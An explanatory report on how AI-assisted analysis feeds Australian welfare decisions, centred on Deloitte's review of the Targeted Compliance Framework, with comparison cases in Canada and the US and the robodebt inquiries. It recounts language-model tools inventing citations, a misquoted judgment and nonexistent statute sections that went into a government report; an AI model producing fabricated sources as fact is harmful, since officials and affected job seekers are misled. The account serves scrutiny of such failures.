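# Assurance, review and disclosure when AI-assisted analysis feeds government decisions about people

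## How analysis made with AI reaches decisions about people

In government, AI-assisted analysis means findings, summaries, classifications, code reviews or advice that officials or their suppliers produce partly with an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Some of it feeds high-impact decisions, which are government decisions with a legal or similarly serious effect on a person, such as granting, cutting or recovering a benefit. The analysis may be done years before the decision, and several organisations may handle the work in between. Someone collects data, an analyst works on it, and the findings become advice to a minister or senior official. That advice shapes a policy or the design of a computer system. An official or the system then decides a person's case, and the person may appeal. AI can be used at any of these steps, and an early mistake affects the later ones unless somebody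 catches it.

Governments used computers in decisions about people long before they used AI. In the Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making*, a Senate committee described five uses of such software: making the decision, making an interim assessment, recommending an outcome to an official, guiding the official through the facts and the law, and doing some of the fact-finding. The software may be only a formula that calculates a payment rate from a statute, or it may be a machine-learning model, whose behaviour comes from patterns in past data rather than rules written by a programmer.

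Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework (TCF) penalises job seekers who do not meet the conditions of their benefits. Its IT system is the older kind of software, which follows written rules. A consulting firm later used AI in its review of that system.

### From a missed appointment to a cancelled payment

The Targeted Compliance Framework (TCF) began in 2018. People who receive income support while they look for work must agree to a job plan, apply for jobs and attend appointments in return. These requirements are known as mutual obligations. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, in *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), put the main payment at A$715.10 to A$836.50 a fortnight outside exceptional cases, below the poverty line of A$978 for a single adult.

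The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for the programme's policy and the IT system that applies it. Employment service providers, outside organisations contracted by DEWR, set most job seekers' obligations and record whether they meet them. Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, decides on financial penalties.

A job seeker who misses an appointment for the first time normally receives only a reminder, according to the consulting firm Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025). After that, the consequences increase. According to staff instructions from Services Australia, either her provider or the IT system identifies the failure. The agency's computers compare the date with other events on her record, such as an exemption, and reject the report if the two conflict. She has five business days to give a valid reason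 or get back in touch before her payment stops. If the provider sees no valid reason, she receives a demerit and moves from the "Green Zone" to the "Warning Zone".

Three demerits within six months lead to a capability interview, in which the provider checks whether her obligations suit her circumstances. Five lead to a capability assessment, in which Services Australia checks the same thing. If both find the obligations appropriate, she enters the "Penalty Zone". Any further failure there stops her payment at once, and a Services Australia officer investigates whether she had a reasonable excuse. If she didn't, she loses one week's payment the first time and two weeks' payment the second time. The third time, she loses the payment altogether, waits four weeks and has to apply again. Three months without a failure return her to the Green Zone.

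None of these zones appears in the legislation. The Department of Social Services' *Description of zones* explains that the law allows a financial penalty for a missed obligation only where a person has failed "persistently". Officials translated that word into five demerits and two capability checks, which a computer can count. Much of system design consists of such translations, and a mistake in one applies to everyone the system covers.

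A shorter route to cancellation bypasses the zones. DEWR's secretary, Simon Duggan, explained in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* that someone whose payment has stopped after a missed obligation may lose it entirely if they neither reconnect nor give a valid reason within four weeks of notice. This route may matter more than the one through the zones. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) reported that providers issued 1,373,295 suspensions to 734,220 job seekers in 2023–24, and that 6,895 of those job seekers went on to financial penalties. The Antipoverty Centre's *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (2026) put cancellations under the four-week rule at more than 80,000 in a single year. The Centre campaigns against these penalties, and the two counts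 may cover different years, but the gap is so large that it would remain even if the counts were considerably wrong.

DEWR paused both routes in stages from July 2024, after becoming concerned that some cancellations were unlawful. The Ombudsman later found that some were. Cancellations under the four-week rule resumed on 26 October 2026, and the department expects the remaining penalties to return in early 2027, according to DEWR's *Assuring the integrity of the Targeted Compliance Framework*.

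Most of the steps that lead a job seeker into the Penalty Zone are outside the appeal system. Job seekers can ask Services Australia to review a suspension and can then go to the Administrative Review Tribunal. But Services Australia does not review demerits, and sends people back to the provider or to DEWR. The Commonwealth Ombudsman noted that nobody can appeal the result of a capability assessment, because it is an administrative step and not a decision under social security law.

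### Where AI can enter

The data is the first point at which AI can affect a decision. Officers at Services Australia rely on notes that providers keep on each job seeker. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found many of these notes minimal and generic. Between July and September 2024, 61% of the decisions that a person was not capable of meeting their obligations depended on information the person had only just disclosed. If an AI tool summarised such a file for an officer, the summary would look tidy but lack the decisive fact.

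Later in the process, an official might use AI to draft a briefing for the secretary, a programmer to turn a section of the Act into code, and tribunal staff to summarise an appellant's papers. In the TCF, the documented use was at the analysis stage.

After several faults came to light, the government hired Deloitte to examine whether the rules in DEWR's system matched the law and government policy. The firm worked on this from December 2024 to June 2025. Years of quick fixes had left the system with thousands of lines of duplicate and conflicting code. Deloitte (2025) explained in a letter to the Department of Finance that DEWR had agreed to let it use a tool built on ChatGPT, OpenAI's language model service, to help with the analysis. Deloitte later reissued its report with corrected references.

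Deloitte's review influenced decisions about people through the rules in the system, not by deciding individual cases. Its scope excluded the legal correctness of individual decisions, human decision-making and the computers at Services Australia, according to DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to the independent assurance review* (2025). Each rule applies to every job seeker whose record meets its conditions. If a reviewer reports that a faulty rule is sound, the department has a reason to leave it in place, and it keeps producing wrong penalties until somebody notices, which can take years. Two defects dating from the launch in July 2018 went undetected until July 2023 and affected 1,165 people, according to figures Deloitte collected.

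A reviewer who wrongly reports a fault can also cause harm, because programmers may then rewrite a lawful rule, and any rewrite is risky in a tangled system. While repairing those 2018 defects, DEWR's technical staff introduced a new one, which led to wrong penalties for 73 more people.

Deloitte concluded that it could give no assurance about the decisions the system produced. DEWR promised to act on the recommendations as a priority and began to test and map every process that might affect a payment. A review that names no job seeker can therefore influence when payments stop, and for whom, across a caseload of hundreds of thousands. An appeal is a poor remedy for an error at this level, because a job seeker who wins gets her own payment back but the rule may stay the same for everyone else.

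### Three things a government can buy

AI reaches government work through three kinds of purchase, and the TCF involved or could involve all of them.

An agency can buy an AI system, in which case it holds the licence, can test the tool before use and can keep logs of its output. It can also buy a consultancy report or other deliverable that the supplier used AI to produce. Unless the supplier discloses its use of AI, the agency sees only the finished product. Or the agency can pay a contractor to run a service, as DEWR does with employment service providers. Under powers that DEWR's secretary delegates to them, these providers approve job plans, judge excuses, record demerits and suspend payments. DEWR spent about A$1.256 billion in 2024–25 on Workforce Australia, the programme they deliver. If a provider's staff began writing their case notes with a chatbot, AI would be shaping decisions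 about benefits even though no agency had bought an AI product.

These purchases can overlap. DEWR bought a report from Deloitte, but it had also licensed the ChatGPT-based tool that Deloitte used and hosted it in its own cloud account. The distinction still matters because every rule has a trigger, the test that decides whether its requirements apply. A rule triggered by the purchase or deployment of an AI system can fail to cover a consultant's report, however much the report affects people.

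### Language models and invented sources

ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program that predicts text. Its developers train it on an enormous body of writing, adjusting billions of internal numbers until it can predict the next fragment of text well from what comes before. To answer a question, the model computes which fragments are likely to come next, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats. Further training pushes the answers towards being useful and correct, and current models get a great deal right. But the model still works by producing plausible text, so the accuracy of its answers depends on how well training has made true statements the plausible ones.

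AI models are prone to inventing citations because citations follow a regular form, with a surname, year, title, journal and page numbers. A model can produce a new one in perfect form, perhaps naming a real professor as the author of a book she never wrote, because nothing in the basic process checks the title against a catalogue. A fabricated reference is a citation, quotation or case summary that an AI model has produced and that matches no real source. Connecting the model to a search engine helps by giving it real documents to work from, but it can still cite a real document for a claim that the document does not support.

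A fabricated reference is easy to expose because anyone with a library catalogue can look for it. Generative AI can also produce a fluent but wrong account of what four hundred lines of code do, which is harder to catch because a reader needs the code, the statute and the skill to compare them. False footnotes are therefore a reason to check the rest of a report, though they do not prove the rest wrong. Repeating the question is no substitute for checking. Jie Lu, a professor who gave evidence to the Senate committee, observed that generative AI can return different content for the same input, so one good answer does not guarantee the next.

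### What the safeguards are

Assurance is evidence, checked by someone able to judge it, that a piece of analysis or a system is good enough for its intended use. People use the word loosely. For example, Deloitte titled its document a Statement of Assurance but said on the second page that the work was advisory and did not follow the standards of Australia's Auditing and Assurance Standards Board.

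Human review and independent review are easy to confuse. In human review, a person examines an AI output or a decision and has the power to change it, as when a Services Australia officer hears a job seeker's excuse before imposing a penalty. Its known weakness is automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In independent review, someone who did not produce the work checks it, so whether a reviewer is independent depends on whose work is being reviewed. Deloitte could review DEWR's system independently because it was outside the department. An independent reviewer of Deloitte's own report would have had to come from outside the team that wrote it, and a sceptical buyer might want one from outside the firm.

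Disclosure means telling someone that AI played a part, and what part. The recipient may be the buyer, the decision-maker, the public or the person affected, and telling one of them does not inform the others. Parties disagree about how much to disclose. The Law Council of Australia argued before the Senate committee that knowing only that AI was used does little to help a person facing a discriminatory outcome, who also needs an intelligible account of the data, the rules and the steps taken against bias. Simon Bush of the Australian Information Industry Association objected that developers who have spent tens of billions of dollars on a model should not have to open it to everyone. The NSW Council for Civil Liberties accepted that private firms have an interest in protecting their models but wanted government agencies to meet a higher standard.

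These ideas lead to nine requirements that a government could impose on AI-assisted analysis. Some protect the buyer of the analysis, and others protect the person the decision is about.

| Requirement | What it involves | What it would mean in the TCF |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Telling a specified recipient where AI did part of the work | Deloitte tells DEWR, and DEWR tells the public, that a language model helped to analyse the code |
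| Source checking | Opening each cited source to confirm that it exists and supports the claim | Someone looks up every footnote before DEWR accepts the report |
| Output testing | Comparing the tool's results with known answers | Engineers run sample records through a coded rule and compare the outcome with the tool's description of it |
| Impact assessment | Documenting, before use, what an AI system could do to the people it affects | DEWR works out who would lose money if the tool misread a rule |
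| Human review | Having a person with the power to change the result examine it | An officer weighs the job seeker's excuse before a penalty applies |
| Independent review | Having someone who did not produce the work check it | A specialist from outside Deloitte checks its code analysis |
| Record-keeping | Keeping the inputs, outputs, versions and reasons | DEWR can reconstruct how a finding about a rule came about |
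| Appeal rights | Giving the affected person a way to have a decision reconsidered and corrected | A job seeker takes her suspension to the tribunal |
| Contract remedies | Giving the buyer a right to correction, repayment or termination | DEWR recovers part of the fee for a defective report |

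## Consultants' reports found to contain AI errors

An unusual amount is publicly known about what went wrong in Deloitte's review of the Targeted Compliance Framework, because two Australian departments later released much of their correspondence with the firm. DEWR engaged Deloitte on 23 December 2024 for about A$440,000. The firm had to deliver a Statement of Assurance (dated 18 June 2025) and a longer Final Report (dated 4 July). DEWR published the review on 14 August, according to a departmental statement quoted by the news site Region.

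### What DEWR agreed to

Deloitte described its use of AI in a letter of 2 September 2025, which the Department of Finance (2025) released under freedom of information law. Deloitte said its team had suggested using generative AI in the review and given DEWR a proposal covering the approach, tools, risks and safeguards. After an internal assessment, the firm said, DEWR consented to the use of a ChatGPT-based tool "to support the performance of code base analysis".

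Shortly before handing over the deliverables, the team used AI for two more jobs, which Deloitte called "publishing related tasks". The team used ChatGPT and MyAssist, the firm's in-house AI platform, which ran on two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. One job was to shorten a summary of a Federal Court case that Deanna Amato brought over robodebt, the government's earlier automated scheme for recovering supposed welfare debts. For the other, staff pasted in their source list and draft footnotes and asked the tools to complete and format the citations according to a style guide.

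The word "complete" probably did much of the damage, because it left the models to invent whatever a half-written footnote lacked.

DEWR's consent did not cover those later jobs. Deloitte described the consent as being for code analysis, and so did deputy secretary Tania Rishniw in a reply of 8 September, among papers released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025). Neither quoted the consent document. Rishniw added that Deloitte had acknowledged breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI use. DEWR had assessed the use of AI that looked risky, but the problems came from a use that nobody had thought to ask about.

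Deloitte wrote to Finance that it had trained its staff to review all AI output against the source material, and that they had done so, correcting some errors and missing others. But six weeks later the firm's chief executive, Joanne Gorton, wrote in Deloitte's *Apology* (2025) that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed on this occasion". The difference matters to a buyer because the review process is too weak if staff followed it and still missed a dozen or more false citations. If they skipped it, the process may be sound and the problem is getting people to use it.

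DEWR carried out the other check. A second set of papers released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) includes an email of 1 July in which a DEWR official sent Deloitte a list of twelve formatting problems in the draft. Nine concerned broken web links, which someone had evidently found by clicking on them, and three concerned page numbers. Clicking on links could not expose the invented books and articles, because they had none. The official's timetable gave DEWR one more day to comment before Deloitte finalised the report.

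### How the errors came to light

Christopher Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that Deloitte had used his colleagues' books to support conclusions inconsistent with their work, according to The Nightly's *Law lecturer Christopher Rudge slams Deloitte's government-funded report written with AI*. He contacted the Australian Financial Review. On 22 August, eight days after the report was published, the newspaper asked DEWR and Deloitte about four cited works.

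Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the same university, had confirmed that two books listed under her name did not exist. An article attributed to another scholar, Carolyn Adams, did not appear to exist either. The fourth work, by the welfare law scholar Terry Carney, was real but had a different title, and the newspaper's enquiry suggested that Carney's argument conflicted with the recommendation Deloitte had used it to support.

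Deloitte answered within hours. At 4.24 that afternoon, it sent the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) a draft press statement for approval, according to the department's papers. The firm proposed to tell the newspaper that the content of each article was accurate and that "a few titles did not fully match the corresponding sources". A DEWR official declined to approve the statement. In a letter that evening, which did not mention AI, Deloitte assured the department that the errors were confined to the footnotes and reference list, apologised for "any inconvenience caused" and supplied corrected references.

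Deloitte had cited one of the invented Crawford books in six footnotes, each with its own page range. In its corrections, it replaced all six with the same real book chapter by Crawford and two colleagues, and gave no page numbers. It replaced the invented Adams article, supposedly about regulating behaviour through social security, with a real article of hers about the structure of the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner. If Deloitte had read the sources and only garbled their titles, it could have gone back to them. It looks as if someone instead searched for real works that might fit sentences already written.

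Five days later the newspaper reported an error in the text itself. Deloitte had quoted a "Justice Davis" on the burden of proof in the Amato case, citing paragraphs 25 and 26. The judge was Jennifer Davies, and her orders contained neither the quoted words nor paragraphs with those numbers. The case number Deloitte gave belonged to an unrelated migration case. The assurance that the errors were confined to the references was therefore wrong.

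DEWR's staff checked the sources one by one. They marked more than forty entries in the Final Report for review and could not find the source for about twenty of them. Many of the other problems were small, such as a wrong year or a misspelt name. But Deloitte had also cited sections 42UC to 42UO of the Social Security (Administration) Act, the Act against which it was supposed to be testing the penalty system, and the staff noted that those sections do not exist.

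Even this check missed problems. The staff accepted a citation that placed one of Carney's articles in the *Monash University Law Review*, although Deloitte's corrected Statement puts it in a different journal. They also accepted a web link that ended in a string of repeated site names joined by plus signs. ChatGPT's search feature leaves such strings when someone copies its answers, so a member of Deloitte's team may have used a chatbot to find some of the sources. Deloitte described using AI only to format and complete an existing list.

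### Who learned about the AI, and when

DEWR knew about the code-analysis tool during the review, but the public did not, because Deloitte left it out of the first version of the Final Report. The use of AI on the citations came out later. Deloitte spoke to the Department of Finance on 25 August and described the citation work in a letter to that department on 2 September, in which it also claimed to have told DEWR the cause of the errors. Six days later, Rishniw objected that "at no point" had anyone told her department that AI was the cause, and asked Deloitte to correct the record with Finance. Deloitte later accepted that it had not initially told DEWR, according to *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025), an Australian Financial Review story. DEWR, which paid for the report, therefore seems to have learned the cause of the errors from Deloitte's letter to Finance.

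The first public disclosure came on Friday 3 October, before a long weekend, when DEWR posted a corrected version of the report. *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* (Tadros and Karp, 2025) describes a new passage in the methodology section, where Deloitte stated that it had used a tool chain based on GPT-4o to deal with "traceability and documentation gaps".

When Deloitte listed its changes for DEWR on 26 September, it mentioned a new passage about the approved code-analysis tool but none about MyAssist or the citations. Deloitte had blamed MyAssist for the false references, but its use became public through the released letters, not the corrected report. Rudge read the new passage as a confession that "the core analysis was done by an AI" and concluded that nobody could trust the recommendations. He had good reason to be suspicious, but by Deloitte's account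 the false citations came from MyAssist, not the tool described in that passage.

On its web page for the report, *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) described the update as "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes". But Tadros and Karp counted more than a dozen deletions of nonexistent references and footnotes, and also found a rewritten reference list.

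### Whether the findings changed

Deloitte has maintained throughout that the errors did not affect its findings. Its chief risk officer directed a second review of both deliverables. Deloitte says this review was independent of the project team, though it was not independent of the firm. Deloitte then reported, in papers released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR), that it had corrected citations, revised the Amato summary and improved the wording, and that the findings and recommendations stood. DEWR agreed that the recommendations had not changed.

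This defence has some merit. Deloitte's main conclusion, that it could not give assurance about the system's decisions, drew far more on code, internal documents and interviews than on law journals. The Commonwealth Ombudsman independently found that the system had cancelled payments unlawfully. In *Greens slam Deloitte's unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025), Greens Senator Barbara Pocock accused Deloitte of "wilful negligence", but her party still relied on the firm's findings to argue that payment suspensions should stop.

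Deloitte also defended its use of Carney, calling the apparent conflict between his argument and its own "largely academic in nature". Carney objects to rigid conditions that treat everyone alike, and Deloitte argued that a system built from separate, flexible parts would leave more room for human assessment. That is a reasonable argument for the recommendation, but it doesn't explain why Deloitte cited Carney's article as support.

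Rudge also pointed out that Deloitte had replaced single false references with several real ones, according to Infinity Compliance's *Deloitte to repay Albanese government after using AI in $440,000 report*, which draws on The Guardian. This suggested to him that the original claims had never been based on any particular evidence. One footnote in the Statement of Assurance fits his description. In June, Deloitte cited two works, one of them an invented Crawford book, to support its statement that it had reviewed the academic literature. In September, it cited nine works for the same statement.

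Karp reported that the corrected version contained new citation errors, and that two academics whose work Deloitte now cited doubted that this work had much to do with welfare compliance. DEWR noted on the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* page that it replaced the report again on 3 February 2026 to fix further errors.

Deloitte also changed its disclaimer. In June it warned that it had not independently verified statements and documents from DEWR, which is normal for a consultant. In the September version, which corrected the false references, Deloitte extended the warning to "academic and non-academic literature", and so promised less checking of sources than it had in June.

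None of this shows whether the code analysis was sound, which matters more for job seekers than the footnotes do. In its letter to Finance, Deloitte described its review of output from the code tool and MyAssist in one sentence. It admitted that the review had missed errors but did not say which tool had made them. The errors it went on to describe were all in citations and sources. None of the released letters describes anyone checking the tool's reading of a sample of the coded rules against the Act. The recommendations stood after the second review, but Deloitte's list of changes gives no sign that the reviewers went back to the code, so this is weak evidence that the underlying analysis was right.

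### What the government got back

Rishniw asked Deloitte to repay the last instalment of its fee, A$97,587.11. She said that payment depended on a Final Report of professional quality and that Deloitte had broken its own policy on telling the client about AI. Deloitte agreed and returned the instalment, about 22% of the fee.

DEWR asked for a refund of the final payment, so the amount depended on the contract's payment schedule and does not measure the harm. Pocock, the Greens' spokesperson on the public service, called for a full refund. Her party also wanted the government to be able to bar suppliers who behave unethically from federal work for up to five years.

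Finance learned of the errors from the press and then began investigating whether Deloitte had breached the government's code of conduct for suppliers, including by its behaviour after the first errors emerged. In a letter of 27 October, it asked the firm how independent its investigators were of the project team, and how it knew that its other work did not contain similar undetected errors. Finance also wrote to every federal agency that had engaged Deloitte in the past year. The investigation was still open on 3 December 2025, according to *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report*, and DEWR officials said they might seek more money if Finance found a breach. Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025) reported that Finance was also reviewing the firm's place on the list of approved suppliers.

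The partner responsible for the report was retiring by then. Natalie James, then DEWR's secretary, told senators she believed Deloitte had disciplined staff for failing to vet AI output, but she did not know how many.

### Similar cases in Canada and the United States

Deloitte's Canadian firm had a similar problem a few months later. Newfoundland and Labrador had paid it almost C$1.6 million for a plan to staff the health system, which the province released in May 2025. The plan covered areas such as recruitment, retention payments and virtual care, so its effect on any one patient or nurse would be indirect. In November a local news outlet, The Independent, reported that the plan contained at least four false citations, after its reporters looked for the cited papers and contacted a researcher named as an author.

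Deloitte Canada replied that it stood by the report's recommendations. It said that AI had not written the report, but that staff had used it "to support a small number of research citations". As in Australia, the errors arose in a supporting task that the firm regarded as minor. Paoli (2025), writing in Fortune that month, found no public information about a refund.

The province's accounting body, which can suspend or restrict a firm's licence, received a complaint about the report but said it could not investigate. In a letter of 28 May 2026, reported by Canadian Accountant, the chair of its complaints committee explained that the province had signed its contract with Deloitte Inc., and the complaint would have required a contract with Deloitte LLP, a separate legal entity.

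Governments have also published false references in reports that consultants did not write. In September 2025 CBC News reported that the Education Accord, a ten-year plan for schools in the same Canadian province, cited at least 15 sources that could not be found. One was a film whose citation matched a made-up example in a university's style guide. People who examined the references suspected AI, but CBC had no proof. The province acknowledged a small number of possible errors and said it would correct them.

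The United States had a more prominent case in May 2025, when the Make America Healthy Again commission, set up by President Trump, published an assessment of chronic disease in children that was to serve as the basis for a national strategy. Reporters at the news outlet NOTUS found that seven of the studies it cited did not exist. An epidemiologist listed as the author of one told them she had not written it. The Washington Post then found that some links in the reference list contained a marker that OpenAI's software attaches to its sources. The White House blamed formatting problems and replaced the file, and the health department insisted the substance was unchanged.

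No supplier was involved in the American case, so there was no fee to recover and the only remedy was a corrected document. A government that writes its own analysis avoids the risk that a contractor will conceal its use of AI, but it also lacks the leverage that Deloitte's last instalment gave DEWR.

### Who finds the errors, and which ones

Outsiders exposed the errors in all four documents. Rudge knew the literature well enough to notice something was wrong, and the journalists in the other cases looked up the references or contacted the supposed authors. The governments that paid for or wrote the documents did not catch the errors before publication.

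Cases like these show that internal checks sometimes fail, in large firms and in national governments, but not that such checks don't work in general. When an official finds a false reference in a draft, she sends it back and the public never hears about it. Because only the errors that got past internal checks become known, these cases don't show how many errors the same checks stopped.

Detection also depended on publication. Rudge could examine Deloitte's report because DEWR had put it on its website. Consultants also write advice that stays inside an agency, where no outside specialist will come across a nonexistent book attributed to a colleague. If false references are as common in unpublished work, most are probably still in the documents.

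Fabricated references are the most common error in these cases, partly because they are easy to prove. Rudge could look up Deloitte's footnotes but not DEWR's code, so he would not have caught a misread penalty rule. The public record therefore contains many false footnotes and hardly any false readings of code or data. This imbalance reflects what outsiders can check more than where AI goes wrong.

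The cases also don't show how often consultants' reports contain AI errors. Deloitte had won contracts worth almost A$25 million from DEWR since 2021, by Tadros and Karp's count, and the public scrutiny fell on one report. Finance sensibly asked the firm whether other clients had raised similar concerns, but clients who had never checked the footnotes would not know about errors in them. Estimating a rate would require checking a sample of documents chosen regardless of whether anyone had complained. The measurements of AI output come closer to doing this.

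Suppliers' explanations are another weak point. On 22 August Deloitte attributed the problem to a few mismatched titles, and on 2 September to inaccurate output from AI tools. By 14 October its chief executive was apologising for a failure of review and oversight. An unnamed source told Tadros and Karp that an internal review had traced the problems to human error. These accounts can be partly reconciled, since people chose the tools and failed to check the output, but each suggests a different remedy. The first alone would have suggested better proofreading. The later explanations came out because officials and journalists kept asking and because two departments released the letters.

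It is harder still to tell whether any of the errors changed a decision about a person. DEWR acted on Deloitte's recommendations, which were the same before and after the corrections, so the false references made no visible difference to what the department did about job seekers' payments. An error in the code analysis could have made a difference, but to find it, someone would have to compare the individual rules with the Act and trace the payments they affected.

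## What inquiries and courts found about automated welfare decisions

Inquiries and courts traced errors in several earlier welfare systems from calculations or coded rules to the payments they changed. Royal commissioners, ombudsmen and judges can demand internal documents, and some can question officials under oath. The people who checked Deloitte's footnotes could do neither. Simple arithmetic and fixed rules caused most of the harm, and in the Netherlands an older kind of machine-learning model added to it. None of the systems used a language model, but the cases still bear on AI-assisted analysis because lawyers, consultants and oversight bodies had chances to catch the errors, and governments would rely on much the same people to catch a language model's errors.

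### How averaging created debts

Robodebt began as a pilot in 2015 and ended in late 2019. The Department of Human Services (DHS), since renamed Services Australia, had to calculate benefits from a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax office gave it annual pay figures. DHS divided the annual figure by 26, treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight and compared it with what they had reported at the time. If the average was higher, the person had to show that their report was right. DHS demanded repayment from anyone who did not do so, including people who never replied. This account comes from *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the National Anti-Corruption Commission's investigation of six people whom the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) had referred to it. Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, led the Royal Commission.

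In a simplified example, a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then loses her job and claims a benefit for the second half. She truthfully reports no income while on the benefit, which is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100.

| | Actual income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Income in each benefit fortnight | A$0 | A$26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 |
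| Benefit due each fortnight | A$500 | A$500 − 0.5 × (A$1,000 − A$100) = A$50 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | A$6,500 | A$650 |
| Benefit she received | A$6,500 | A$6,500 |
| Debt | A$0 | A$5,850 |

The computer's arithmetic is correct, but it produces a debt of A$5,850 that she never owed. Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but many people on benefits have earnings that vary.

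The National Anti-Corruption Commission accepted evidence that DHS had long used averaging as a last resort, after an officer had looked for better information and found too little. Officers could investigate fewer than 30,000 cases a year. The proposal that went to a Cabinet committee in March 2015 was based on about 867,000 "interventions" over three years. DHS could reach that number, and the promised savings of A$1.2 billion, only by averaging automatically whenever somebody failed to respond, as 60% of people did in the pilot. The plan therefore depended on removing the human review that had kept averaging rare.

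The government wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court, who approved a class action settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth* (2021), said the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion in debts from about 433,000 people. News reports valued the settlement at A$1.2 billion, which was mostly refunds and cancelled debts and included A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

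DHS claimed that Deanna Amato owed about A$2,750 and took her tax refund towards the alleged debt. She sued with the help of Victoria Legal Aid, and the Commonwealth conceded in November 2019. With both sides' consent, Justice Jennifer Davies then declared the demand invalid because the averaged figure was not enough to satisfy a decision-maker that Amato owed the debt. The case helped to end the scheme, but it is a weak precedent because the parties agreed, so the court did not have to decide a contested argument or give full reasons.

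Earlier challenges had achieved less. Madeleine Masterton sued before Amato did, but the department recalculated her debt as zero before the court could rule. Terry Carney, the scholar whose article Deloitte later misused, had rejected averaging in 2017 as a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals. DHS did not appeal against his decisions, and the tribunal did not publish first-instance welfare rulings. People who won had their debts reconsidered, but DHS kept averaging other people's income. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme later recommended that agencies bring significant tribunal decisions to senior officials' attention, and that the tribunal's successor publish important ones.

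### The advice that nobody finished

Lawyers at the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for benefits policy, advised as early as 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The Cabinet committee did not learn of this advice, and the proposal it approved mentioned neither averaging nor the legal problem. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at DHS, had told DSS officials that a revised version would not use averaging, and had then directed a subordinate to make cosmetic changes to support that claim. The Commission classed this as serious corrupt conduct.

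By January 2017 the press was reporting many complaints about false debts. A DHS lawyer drafted questions for a legal review of the whole process, but nobody commissioned the review. The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that the most likely reason was that Malisa Golightly, a deputy secretary, decided not to "scare the horses" by seeking outside advice.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, which was independent of both departments, was investigating the scheme at the same time. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a senior DSS official, intentionally misled that investigation. Holmes had already found that officials passed on the 2014 advice and falsely explained that it concerned a different proposal. In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was operating consistently with the law, and DHS resumed it. An independent review that relies on the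 agency for its facts can therefore leave people worse off than no review, because the agency can cite the favourable result.

Another warning came in 2018, in advice the law firm Clayton Utz prepared for DSS. According to Lawyers Weekly, the advice was never finalised and did not reach the DSS secretary, who said she first heard of it in November 2019. Holmes called the practice of leaving advice in draft an "alarming feature". Officials can learn of a risk from a draft without being obliged to act on it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that, within three months of receiving draft legal advice, both agencies either have it finalised or record why they decided not to.

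### The PwC report that never arrived

In February 2017, DHS also hired the consulting firm PwC, for A$853,859 before tax, to review its compliance work. The contract required a final report. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reconstructed what happened next from emails and testimony.

PwC's proposal included a question about the legal basis of the department's compliance rules, but its scope did not cover whether averaging produced accurate debts. So in its 106-page draft, PwC called the overall intent of the measures sound and recommended redesigning how DHS carried them out. Even if PwC had delivered the draft, DHS would have learned little about the fault that made the scheme unlawful.

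PwC's review was formally independent because the firm was outside DHS, but most of its team worked in DHS's offices, close to Golightly, the official with most to lose from the review. She revised their presentation for the minister in detail. At 10.30 one evening she asked them to add a clear statement that the online approach was right, provided that was PwC's view. A partner agreed 13 minutes later. Another partner, Shane West, soon asked in an email how far the firm was "selling the message" of Golightly rather than presenting its own analysis.

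PwC presented to the minister, Alan Tudge, on 22 May 2017. It never delivered the report, but in June DHS invited it to invoice for the second half of the fee and then paid it. Neither side kept a written record of why. Jason McNamara, the DHS manager who set the scope, testified that he had been buying "arms, legs and brains" and was not interested in outputs. Crikey (2023) reported that PwC promised to return the whole fee after Holmes drew attention to the payment.

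Two inquiries disagreed about who stopped the report. Holmes inferred that Kathryn Campbell, the DHS secretary, stopped it to protect the department's reputation and her own. The National Anti-Corruption Commission took further evidence and concluded that Golightly had probably made the decision without Campbell. The Commission also thought the report and the slides were equally damning, although Holmes had thought the report far more critical. According to the Commission, officials feared that someone would leak the report or obtain it under freedom of information law, whereas the slides were attached to a Cabinet submission and likely to stay secret.

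The disagreement helps show what inquiries can establish. The Commonwealth gave the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme more than 958,000 documents, and 115 witnesses testified, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). No outside critic of a consultant's report has access to anything comparable. Yet the Royal Commission still complained of a lack of direct evidence and had to reason from emails and briefs. Golightly had died before it began, and by 2025 several PwC and DHS witnesses could not remember who had said what. The documents firmly establish that DHS paid for a deliverable it never received, but they are weaker evidence of motive.

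Inquiries, like the reports of false references, cover only failures, so Holmes's evidence cannot show how often legal advice or an outside review stops a flawed debt scheme.

### What the Royal Commission recommended

Recommendation 17.1 of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme asks the Commonwealth to consider legislation that would give automation in government services a consistent legal framework. Where an agency uses automated decision-making, it lists three safeguards:

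- People affected by decisions should have a clear path to a review.
- The agency's website should disclose to the public that it uses automated decision-making and explain in plain language how the process works.
- The agency should make its business rules and algorithms available so that independent experts can examine them.

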